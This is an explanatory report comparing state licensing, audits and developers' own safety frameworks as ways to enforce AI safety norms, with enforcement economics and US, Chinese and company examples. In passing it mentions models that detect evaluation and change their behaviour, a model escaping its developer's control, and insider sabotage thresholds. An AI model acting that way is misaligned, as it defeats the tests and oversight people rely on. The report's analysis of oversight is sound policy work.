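# Who should enforce AI safety norms: the state or the developers themselves

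## What it means to enforce a safety norm, and who can do it

An AI safety norm is a standard for building, releasing or using artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. Some norms are law, while others are promises companies have made or habits that people in the industry expect of each other. A typical norm requires a company to hold back a model above a certain level of danger until it has put particular safeguards in place. Most norms concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though the exact definition varies from law to law.

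A written safety norm changes little unless someone enforces it. The state can do that through licences, regulators and courts, and developers can do it through their own policies, refusals and pauses. Opinion on which is better has shifted considerably. In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that by 2025 the US federal government was opposing attempts by individual states to regulate these models. The state bills that became law were mostly modest ones, which resemble what companies were already doing. Public and private enforcement therefore overlap in practice, and it helps to break enforcement into its parts before asking who should do it.

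### The four tasks

Enforcing a safety norm involves four tasks: writing the norm, detecting possible breaches, deciding whether a breach occurred, and imposing a penalty or stopping the activity. Writing the norm is included because it determines what counts as a breach. A different body can carry out each task.

Different bodies can carry out different enforcement tasks, as a football match shows. Ellickson's *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, a study of how private associations discipline people, begins with the 2014 World Cup game in which the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit an Italian defender. FIFA, the sport's world federation, had written the rules. Four match officials were responsible for detecting violations, but all of them missed the bite, even though the defender bared his shoulder to show them the mark. Two days later, FIFA's Disciplinary Committee banned Suárez for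 four months and for nine national-team matches, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. FIFA's Appeal Committee upheld the penalties, as did the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which is not a state court. Neither the defender nor any Brazilian prosecutor brought a case.

AI laws also divide enforcement between developers and the state. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, companies design and disclose their own risk practices and government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) sets out this approach for the officials who have to run it. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the developer writes a safety framework and must report its critical incidents within 72 hours, while a new state office oversees the developers and a university centre evaluates their models and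 helps to review the frameworks. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Anthropic has proposed dividing the four tasks among more parties than any other AI example does. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises a draft federal bill that the company shared with members of Congress. Developers would write and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review the plans and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. Only the department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The judge would need to find a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape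 from its developer's control. The bill is an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

An enforcement arrangement can fail because nobody is responsible for one of the tasks. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, notes that scholars often consider monitoring ineffective without enough reward or punishment behind it, even where an industry partly regulates itself. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a similar test from political theory, under which accountability requires information about what someone did, a competent body to which they must justify it, and consequences if that body is not satisfied. Rost compares six oversight arrangements and finds that the voluntary commitments of frontier developers have the weakest design, even though they are what actually operates for the most capable existing systems.

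### Who enforces, and against whom

Ellickson lists five sources of control over behaviour: the actor's own conscience, retaliation by the person acted upon, diffuse social pressure such as gossip and ostracism, private organisations, and governments. Lawyers tend to think of the state first, which he considers a serious mistake. His list sorts enforcers well enough, but for AI it also matters whom the enforcer is acting against, because a developer restraining itself raises very different problems from one restraining a competitor.

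In centralised enforcement, one public authority makes decisions that bind every developer in its territory. That territory may be a single US state, so a company that operates across the country answers to several such authorities at once. It must report a critical incident within 15 days in California but within 72 hours in New York. Schiff, drawing on earlier work, lists lower costs, economies of scale and easier coordination as advantages of central authority. The worry is that a single institution is more brittle and easier for the industry to capture.

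Unilateral enforcement is enforcement by one developer on its own judgement. It comes in three forms, according to the target:

- Against itself, a developer can delay a release, pause training or keep a model internal. It usually writes down in advance when it will do so, in a safety framework, which is a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards.
- Against its customers, a developer can refuse a request, write limits into a contract or cut off access. Its power here comes from owning the service.
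- Against its rivals, a developer has neither ownership nor contract to rely on. Acting anyway would be self-help, the term for a wronged or threatened party enforcing its own claim without a court. The extreme case is a pivotal act, in which a developer uses powerful AI to force all rival AI projects to stop.

Unilateral enforcement is narrower than what economists call decentralised enforcement. *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions* (Aldashev and Zanarone, 2012) models a ruler who punishes violators directly under centralised enforcement, but rewards strong individuals for punishing them under decentralised enforcement. A lone developer has no ruler to reward it. The paper's starting point still applies to a lone developer as well as a ruler, because a punishment that is burdensome to administer may not be credible, and without credibility it won't deter violations.

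Several mixed forms lie between the public authority and the lone developer. An industry body sets common rules for its member companies, much as FIFA does for football, but has little power over companies that don't join. A licensed auditor is a private firm that the state authorises to check developers, which some proposals call an independent verification organisation. The state delegates part of its enforcement work to these private bodies and supervises them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on the risks of many interacting AI agents, describes a version in which licensed auditors and insurers compete to provide oversight and to certify that companies meet public safety goals.

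Another mixed arrangement centralises judgement but leaves punishment to many parties. In *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?*, Hadfield and Weingast argue that a legal order needs a central way to classify conduct as wrongful, but does not necessarily need a central power to punish it, provided that ordinary people have reason to help punish violations. For AI, this might mean that a public body declares a release to be in breach and leaves customers, insurers and cloud providers to stop doing business with the developer. They might not do so, since each would lose money.

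### Why two careful developers may both turn careless

Enforcement would be unnecessary if developers followed safety norms out of self-interest. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why they might not.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 10. Safeguards cost a developer 2. If both use safeguards or both skip them, each gets 5 of the prize. If only one skips them, it gets to market sooner and takes 9, leaving its rival 1. Each developer that skips safeguards also causes accidents, which cost each of the two developers 2 in expectation.

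If both take care, each gets 5 minus 2 for safeguards, or 3. If only one skips the safeguards, it gets 9 minus 2 for accidents, or 7. Its careful rival gets 1, minus 2 for safeguards and another 2 for accidents it did not cause, or −3. If both skip the safeguards, each gets 5 minus 4 for accidents, or 1.

| | Rival takes care | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer takes care** | 3 each | developer −3, rival 7 |
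| **Developer skips** | developer 7, rival −3 | 1 each |

Skipping raises a developer's payoff from 3 to 7 if its rival is careful, and from −3 to 1 if its rival is careless. Skipping adds 4 in either case, so both developers skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions on one side do not solve it, because a developer that takes care alone gets −3, the lowest payoff.

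The result depends heavily on the assumption that a developer gains market share by skipping safeguards. Skipping saves it 2 on safeguards and loses it 2 in accidents, so the whole net gain of 4 is market share. Anyone who thinks developers will behave without enforcement has most reason to dispute this part of the example. If the careless developer itself lost more than 6 in accidents by skipping a safeguard, it would do better by taking care whatever its rival did. If customers gave no extra business to whoever came first, the gain would fall to zero. The example also covers only one round, whereas real developers meet repeatedly and can respond later to a rival's carelessness.

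If the temptation is real, though, a fine removes it when the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds 4. If the enforcer detects one breach in five, the fine must exceed 4 divided by 0.2, or 20, which is twice the whole prize. At a 50% chance of detection, a fine above 8 is enough, and at 80%, a fine above 5.

The standard theory sets the fine slightly differently, basing it on the harm done to others. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, set the best fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that the expected fine equals the harm. In the example, skipping does 6 of harm to the rival and is detected with probability 0.2, which gives a fine of 30 before counting any harm to the public. Enforcement mistakes also raise the fine needed to deter skipping. Suppose the enforcer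 wrongly clears a tenth of the guilty developers it investigates and wrongly fines a tenth of the innocent ones. Skipping then raises the chance of a fine by only 16 percentage points (0.2 times the difference between 0.9 and 0.1), and the fine needed to deter it rises from 20 to 25.

Since only the product of the fine and the probability of being caught matters here, a state could save money by inspecting less and fining more, as long as violators can pay the larger fines. Polinsky and Shavell trace the argument for fewer inspections and higher fines to the economist Gary Becker. A developer that owns nothing beyond the 7 it won by skipping can lose at most 7, so the enforcer would have to catch it more than 57% of the time to deter it. A state that wants fines to work on AI developers therefore probably has to spend on detection, or use a sanction such as a halted release, which does not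 depend on how much money the developer has.

New York's fines look small by this measure. The RAISE Act covers large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is $200,000. If the act changes how developers behave, the fine is unlikely to be the main reason, though publicity might be.

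Victims could in principle punish violators themselves by suing. Polinsky and Shavell think private suits work well when victims know who harmed them, and that society may need public investigators when they do not. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may not know which model the attackers used. The law can also penalise either the harm itself or a dangerous act that makes harm more likely, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank or releasing an AI model without safeguards. Penalties for the act can be lower and still deter, which matters when the possible harm is far larger than the violator's assets.

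### One norm under a licence, a company policy and an audit

One example of a safety norm is that no developer should release a model with dangerous cyber capability without set safeguards. The scenario was hypothetical until April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find on its own thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems.

A licence is permission that a developer must obtain from a public authority before it starts and that the authority can withdraw. Officials define the dangerous level and the safeguards, examine the model before release, and approve or refuse its release. Releasing without permission is a breach, so the enforcer does not have to wait for an attack to discover it. The United States had no such licence in law in 2026. The June executive order asks developers for up to 30 days of early access and uses a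 classified benchmark to decide which models it covers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the scheme as voluntary. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as de facto licensing under a framework that the administration had not published.

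Under a company policy, the same norm becomes an "if-then commitment": if a model has the capability, the safeguards must be in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks, which commonly require companies to test the model's capabilities before applying safeguards and analyse the remaining risk afterwards. The company sets the threshold, its staff run the tests, its managers judge the results, and the only sanction is its own decision to hold the model back. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The same paper cites governance researcher Schuett's warning that pausing is so expensive that companies have strong reasons to comply only superficially. This corresponds to the 4 in the example above,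 from the company's point of view.

In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer tested the model and applied safeguards as it said it would. The auditor looks for breaches and gives an opinion on whether one occurred, but normally cannot stop a release, so a regulator, a court or an embarrassed board has to act on the finding. California makes outside audits optional and asks developers only to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. Illinois has made annual independent audits compulsory from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor who comes once a year may well learn of an unsafe release months after it happened.

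## State licensing: permission before training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer must persuade the state that a model is safe enough before training or releasing it. A regulator who discovers an unsafe model after release can fine the developer, but by then attackers may have used or copied the model.

Registration is weaker than licensing, because the developer only has to tell the government that a model exists and may then go ahead. Disclosure rules give the public information and leave people to act on it. Liability rules let the developer release what it likes but make it compensate anyone the model harms. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that these categories blur in practice. American pesticide makers "register" their products, for example, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of each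 one before approving it. Whether an official can refuse permission is a more reliable sign of a licence than what the rule is called.

### From trigger to revocation

The United States has no statutory licence for frontier models, so most of the detail on how licensing would work comes from proposals. Belfield (2024) offers one of the fullest in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, building up a licensing regime in stages from duties that governments had already begun to impose.

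A licensing law needs a test to decide which developers must apply. The test is usually based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the usual threshold is 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion. Belfield accepts compute as a stand-in for danger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but often learns what the model can do only after training, or even after release.

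Requiring licenses based on a model's capabilities would target the danger directly. However, researchers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and a model below the threshold can cross it later when someone adds software tools or finds a better way to prompt it. Guha and colleagues add that a developer could adjust a model to score below the threshold while keeping its abilities. Company size is easier to check. In 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed requiring licenses for platforms with enough users and sales, but such a rule would probably have missed OpenAI before ChatGPT made it famous.

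The core of the application is a safety case, a structured argument that the training run or release is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators already write safety cases. In theirs, AI developers would describe the capabilities and risks they expect, their security arrangements and their testing plans.

A developer might need a licence before training a model as well as before releasing it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argue that a release licence alone may come too late, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and a company can use one extensively in-house. They cite precedents for controlling development. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security and accept inspections.

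Government or independent testers then examine the model. They need deep access, perhaps including the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. In Belfield's scheme, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before it approves or refuses the model.

Approval comes with conditions, such as protecting the weights from theft and keeping a register of incidents. The conditions are hard to write because developers frequently update deployed models, and an update can alter the behaviour that the regulator tested. The rules therefore need a threshold for how large a change requires a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe some changes in advance, so that the original approval covers them.

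Inspectors check that licence holders keep to the conditions and that nobody is training without permission. Under one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be running an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

If inspectors find a breach, the regulator can suspend the licence until the developer fixes the problem, or revoke it. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill, includes a power to suspend development. Belfield would also stop companies outside the scheme from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips, which could prevent a breach.

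Revoking a license works well against a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it does little against an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the copies stay on other people's machines. Licensing for open-weight models therefore depends almost entirely on the decision before release.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors as models

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use three US regulators as templates for AI licensing. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they favour restricting dangerous models.

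| Regulator | What needs approval | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | An aircraft's design, then the manufacture of copies | Approval of training, then of releasing the weights or offering access |
| Food and Drug Administration | A drug, after laboratory research and human trials, with monitoring once it is on sale | Review at each stage of development and after release |
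| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Construction of a reactor, then its operation | Built-in protection against accidents and theft of the weights |

Drug approval is an attractive model because exposure grows in steps, from the laboratory to a few volunteers and eventually to the public. But a drug trial tests only whether a given dose treats a given illness safely, and a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use. Guha and colleagues compare testing AI models with car crash tests, which are informative because engineers know what common crashes look like and can imitate them. A regulator testing a new AI model has to guess many of the ways people will use it.

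Drug review is also slow. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though researchers found that the agency may have sped up partly by relying on less evidence. A developer that releases several models a year could not wait that long for each.

The reactor licence is perhaps the closest match in structure. Like a reactor, a frontier model is expensive to build and can become dangerous before the first customer uses it, so separate permissions for building and operating make sense. Reactor rules also require features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher's AI equivalents include keeping computers off outside networks and blocking attempts to move the weights out.

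### The proposals of 2023 and 2025

The best-known call for AI licensing came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*, 2024). OpenAI itself would have needed a licence. The agency could also revoke licences and would make sure that developers met safety standards. The proposal as quoted does not specify the capability threshold or the content of the standards.

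Two months later Anderljung and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, proposed a more detailed scheme, with a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. A developer would earn the deployment licence by showing that it met safety standards. Their initial standards cover risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment rules that depend on the assessed risk, and reassessment when new information appears.

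The proposal by Anderljung and colleagues was more conditional than the debate around it suggested. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and reserved it for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. Governments would need better tests and more expert staff before they could license models.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further that year, proposing a framework in which a new independent body would license companies that deployed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk situations. Licence holders would have had to register their models, test them before release, report incidents and submit to audits.

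In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme, including classified tests and mock attacks by teams as skilled as real attackers. Developers would have to take part and hand over any code, training data, weights or other information the department requested. Nobody could deploy a covered system, even as open source, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas New York's RAISE Act allows at most $1 million for a first violation.

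The bill is severe, but it does not amount to licensing. Its text contains no approval decision and sets no pass mark, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as placing "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency. A developer that had cooperated could still release a model that did terribly in the tests. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

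Compulsory testing could still be useful even if the state had no veto, since a developer's board would find a bad result hard to ignore. But tests would miss dangers that appear only in use. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of Guha's co-authors, told lawmakers to combine such tests with reports of harmful events after release, according to Biometric Update.

### China's filing before public release

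Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a security assessment and a filing from companies whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people. The developer assesses its own model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office reviews them and passes the application to the national office. The official term is "filing", but a company covered by the rule is not supposed to launch until the regulator has accepted it, so in practice this is close to a licence.

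A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets a pass mark, which the American bill lacks. In one check, human reviewers ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. China's regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, so prior review has not stopped Chinese companies from launching many services.

China's tests for AI services deal largely with forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. The rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they don't require permission before training. The Chinese system is good evidence that a state can review hundreds of AI services before release. It is much less clear whether the same reviewers would recognise a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

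### The economic case for permission in advance

Victims of AI accidents could sue afterwards, so licensing has to be worth the extra trouble. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell argues that the choice between lawsuits and regulation depends on whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether whoever caused the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

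A strong argument for licensing AI is that developers may be unable to pay for the damage they cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $20 billion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion. The developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from lawsuits is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would prevent $2 billion of expected damage, but the developer would lose money by buying it because its own expected loss would fall by only $200 million.

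The chance of escaping a lawsuit makes this worse. If victims could trace only half of such accidents to the model, the developer's expected loss would fall to $100 million. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no functioning court to sue in.

Liability mostly makes better use of knowledge than licensing does, because developers understand their own models better than officials do. But the government knows more about some threats, since much of its information about weapons and foreign attackers is secret. The classified tests in the 2025 bill could use that information.

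The administrative cost of licensing depends on how many developers need a licence. Courts spend money on a case only when someone brings one, while a licensing office has to examine every application, including those for harmless models. Belfield thought in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that each did only one or two frontier training runs a year. That comes to at most 20 training applications a year, which a modest office could handle. Licensing every AI product would cost much more.

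A state can combine licensing with liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using both regulation and liability generally works better than using either alone, because regulators know too little to set precautions correctly and liability is too weak when injurers escape suit or cannot pay. This is a reason not to let an AI licence protect its holder from lawsuits, since a developer that knows of a danger the regulator missed should still risk being sued if it keeps quiet.

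### Objections to licensing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the state could not enforce a licensing requirement because malicious developers can ignore it. Finding them would require monitoring data centres, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training became cheaper. The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell at that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.3 × 10^24 seven years later, far below the licensing threshold.

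Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, similarly compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio in a Brookings article. His agency closed one illegal station that consisted of an ordinary laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects unlicensed AI to be just as easy to set up, because people can download open models and modify them.

Belfield replies that the largest training runs are nothing like pirate radio. If the trend he follows continues, a frontier run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of advanced chips. One to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, while the dual-use goods under international nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He concedes that his scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms removed the need for so much compute.

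Both sides could be right about different developers. Licensing can catch the first company to reach a dangerous capability, but probably not the hundredth. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might delay developers by a few years, which they consider a small gain. How much the delay helps depends on how people use it. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model becomes less risky as society's defences improve, and a few years of patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA could help a lot. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument.

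Even an enforceable licence may end up serving the companies that hold it. Wheeler, whose agency oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves, says broadcast licences gradually came to protect their holders' businesses more than the public. Narayanan and Kapoor see the AI companies' lobbying for a licence as regulatory capture already under way. They also worry that if thousands of applications run on the same few approved models, one security flaw could affect them all.

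The usual remedy for the entry barrier is to set a high threshold for requiring a license, which exempts small companies. Anderljung and colleagues would add subsidies for smaller developers, and they suggest making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry they regulated. A high threshold helps a start-up that stays small more than one about to cross it. The start-up about to cross may be the only serious challenger to the incumbents, and it would face its first license application just as it began to compete with them.

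A regulator also needs experts who understand the models, and it has to keep up as the models change. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire and retain enough of these experts. An agency without its own would have to rely on the industry's, which makes regulatory capture more likely. Guha and colleagues also cite an example from medicine of rules that weren't enforced. In a sample of clinical trials that had to report results to a federal database, sponsors broke the reporting rules in almost 55% of the trials, but officials avoided imposing the possible penalties of thousands of dollars a day.

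Mark and Scher think that slow administrative procedure is among the largest obstacles to AI licensing, and they propose that Congress delegate flexible rule-making to an agency. The 2025 bill, by contrast, would require Congress to pass a joint resolution before any new definition of a covered system proposed by the Energy Secretary could take effect. That protects developers from a sudden extension of the rules, but the threshold could be out of date for years. The FDA offers a more encouraging precedent on expertise. It approved its first AI-enabled medical device in 1995 and had approved more than 500 by October 2022, although these devices have much narrower uses than a frontier model.

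In the United States, licensing also raises a First Amendment problem, because software can count as protected speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that the licence was a prior restraint, a government restriction that stops speech before it happens. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the status of software remains unsettled.

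Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights. They think a release licence could survive in court as an administrative restraint if it gave developers fair procedures. Classifying AI research as secret would be far harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Both authors favour restriction, but their predictions suggest that a licence would be safer in court if it controlled access to the model and left scientific papers alone.

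They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a law, since courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. An administration that tried to require licences by executive order would have a weak legal case if a developer sued.

### The record of US chip-export licences

The United States licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and many details of how it had done so became public in November 2026. These disclosures reveal little about whether officials could judge a model's safety, because the licences cover chips rather than models and are meant to keep technology from a rival country. They reveal more about how a government behaves when a permit is worth billions to a powerful company.

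According to press reports and congressional documents summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, including some with ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

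The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee then released licensing records. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now counts as Chinese military companies. Neither chipmaker had delivered any of these chips by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The records therefore show what officials were willing to permit, but not that the permits did any harm.

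Enforcement is more disputed. According to the Times, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling restricted chips. The investigation reportedly lasted until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November 2026. House Democrats are investigating an unproven allegation that Nvidia holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions.

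According to Lau and colleagues, President Trump also lobbied Nvidia's directors to take Huang back after he resigned on 12 November. The directors did so 11 days later. An official who knows that the president wants a particular person to run a company may find it hard to refuse that company a licence, even if the rules require it. Officials who license AI models could face the same pressure, especially if the government depends on the developer for military or intelligence work.

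Chips should also be easier to control than model weights. They are physical objects that officials can count and smugglers have to move, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them with almost no effort. Even so, the chip rules had a large gap that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule to address this until 16 November 2026.

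The licences did leave a record. The committee chairman could publish the number of chips and the names of buyers because companies had needed the government's permission and officials had written down what they granted. When a developer decides alone that its model is safe to release, the equivalent records usually stay inside the company.

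## Developers binding themselves: safety frameworks and pauses

A developer that decides alone whether its model is safe usually follows a safety framework it wrote itself. It can act on the framework within hours, without waiting for a legislature, but it can also rewrite the framework when a promise becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. Still, by the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed important work for safety reasons.

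### From a dangerous capability to a decision

A framework starts by naming the capabilities that would make a model dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four such thresholds:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- It could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
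- It could have so much access and independence inside an important organisation that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe becomes plausible.
- It could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including teams that work on AI.

The research threshold shows how hard it is to turn a concern into a measurable test. Anthropic treats it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If models' effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other sources of progress are declining. There are reasons for setting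 the threshold there, but Anthropic is also building the models that might cross it.

The developer then tests whether a model has reached a threshold. Since October 2024 Anthropic has not committed to particular tests in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them first. Its staff must instead argue that the model is far enough from the threshold. They can therefore use better tests as they appear, but outsiders have no pass mark like the 90% in China's technical standard. Even tests run in good faith can mislead, because recent models, as Rost notes, detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

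A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. For the simpler weapons threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After approving the report, they normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body within Anthropic's structure. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group from across the company assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership (OpenAI, 2025). A board committee can delay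 a major release until it considers the safety concerns resolved.

Outsiders see part of this process. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with some passages removed, and shows the full text to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously. It must get an outside review only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and omits so much that readers cannot judge the risk. The trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model.

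Whether OpenAI broke its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how the framework is interpreted. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the framework's "high" level of cyber risk. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came together with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. OpenAI was therefore interpreting a rule that it had also written and applied.

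### What happens if a rival does not follow

Both companies have prepared for a rival that takes less care. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line had drawn criticism. Under the framework, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

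Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the industry recommendations, or match its competitors, only in certain situations.

| What Anthropic believes | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
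| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a developer to delay when a careless rival is close behind, as in the two-developer example, where taking care alone gave the lowest payoff. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to. OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its requirements in response to a careless rival. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive and Amodei both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

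Letting developers take rivals' behaviour into account gives them all the same excuse. Suppose five developers each offer a model that could help an attacker, who needs only one. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change little because four would remain, but if all five withdrew theirs, the attacker would have none.

Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis and sets extra conditions for using it. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because rivals pose that risk anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. These conditions make the excuse more visible and probably harder to use casually, but Anthropic can still use it.

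### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

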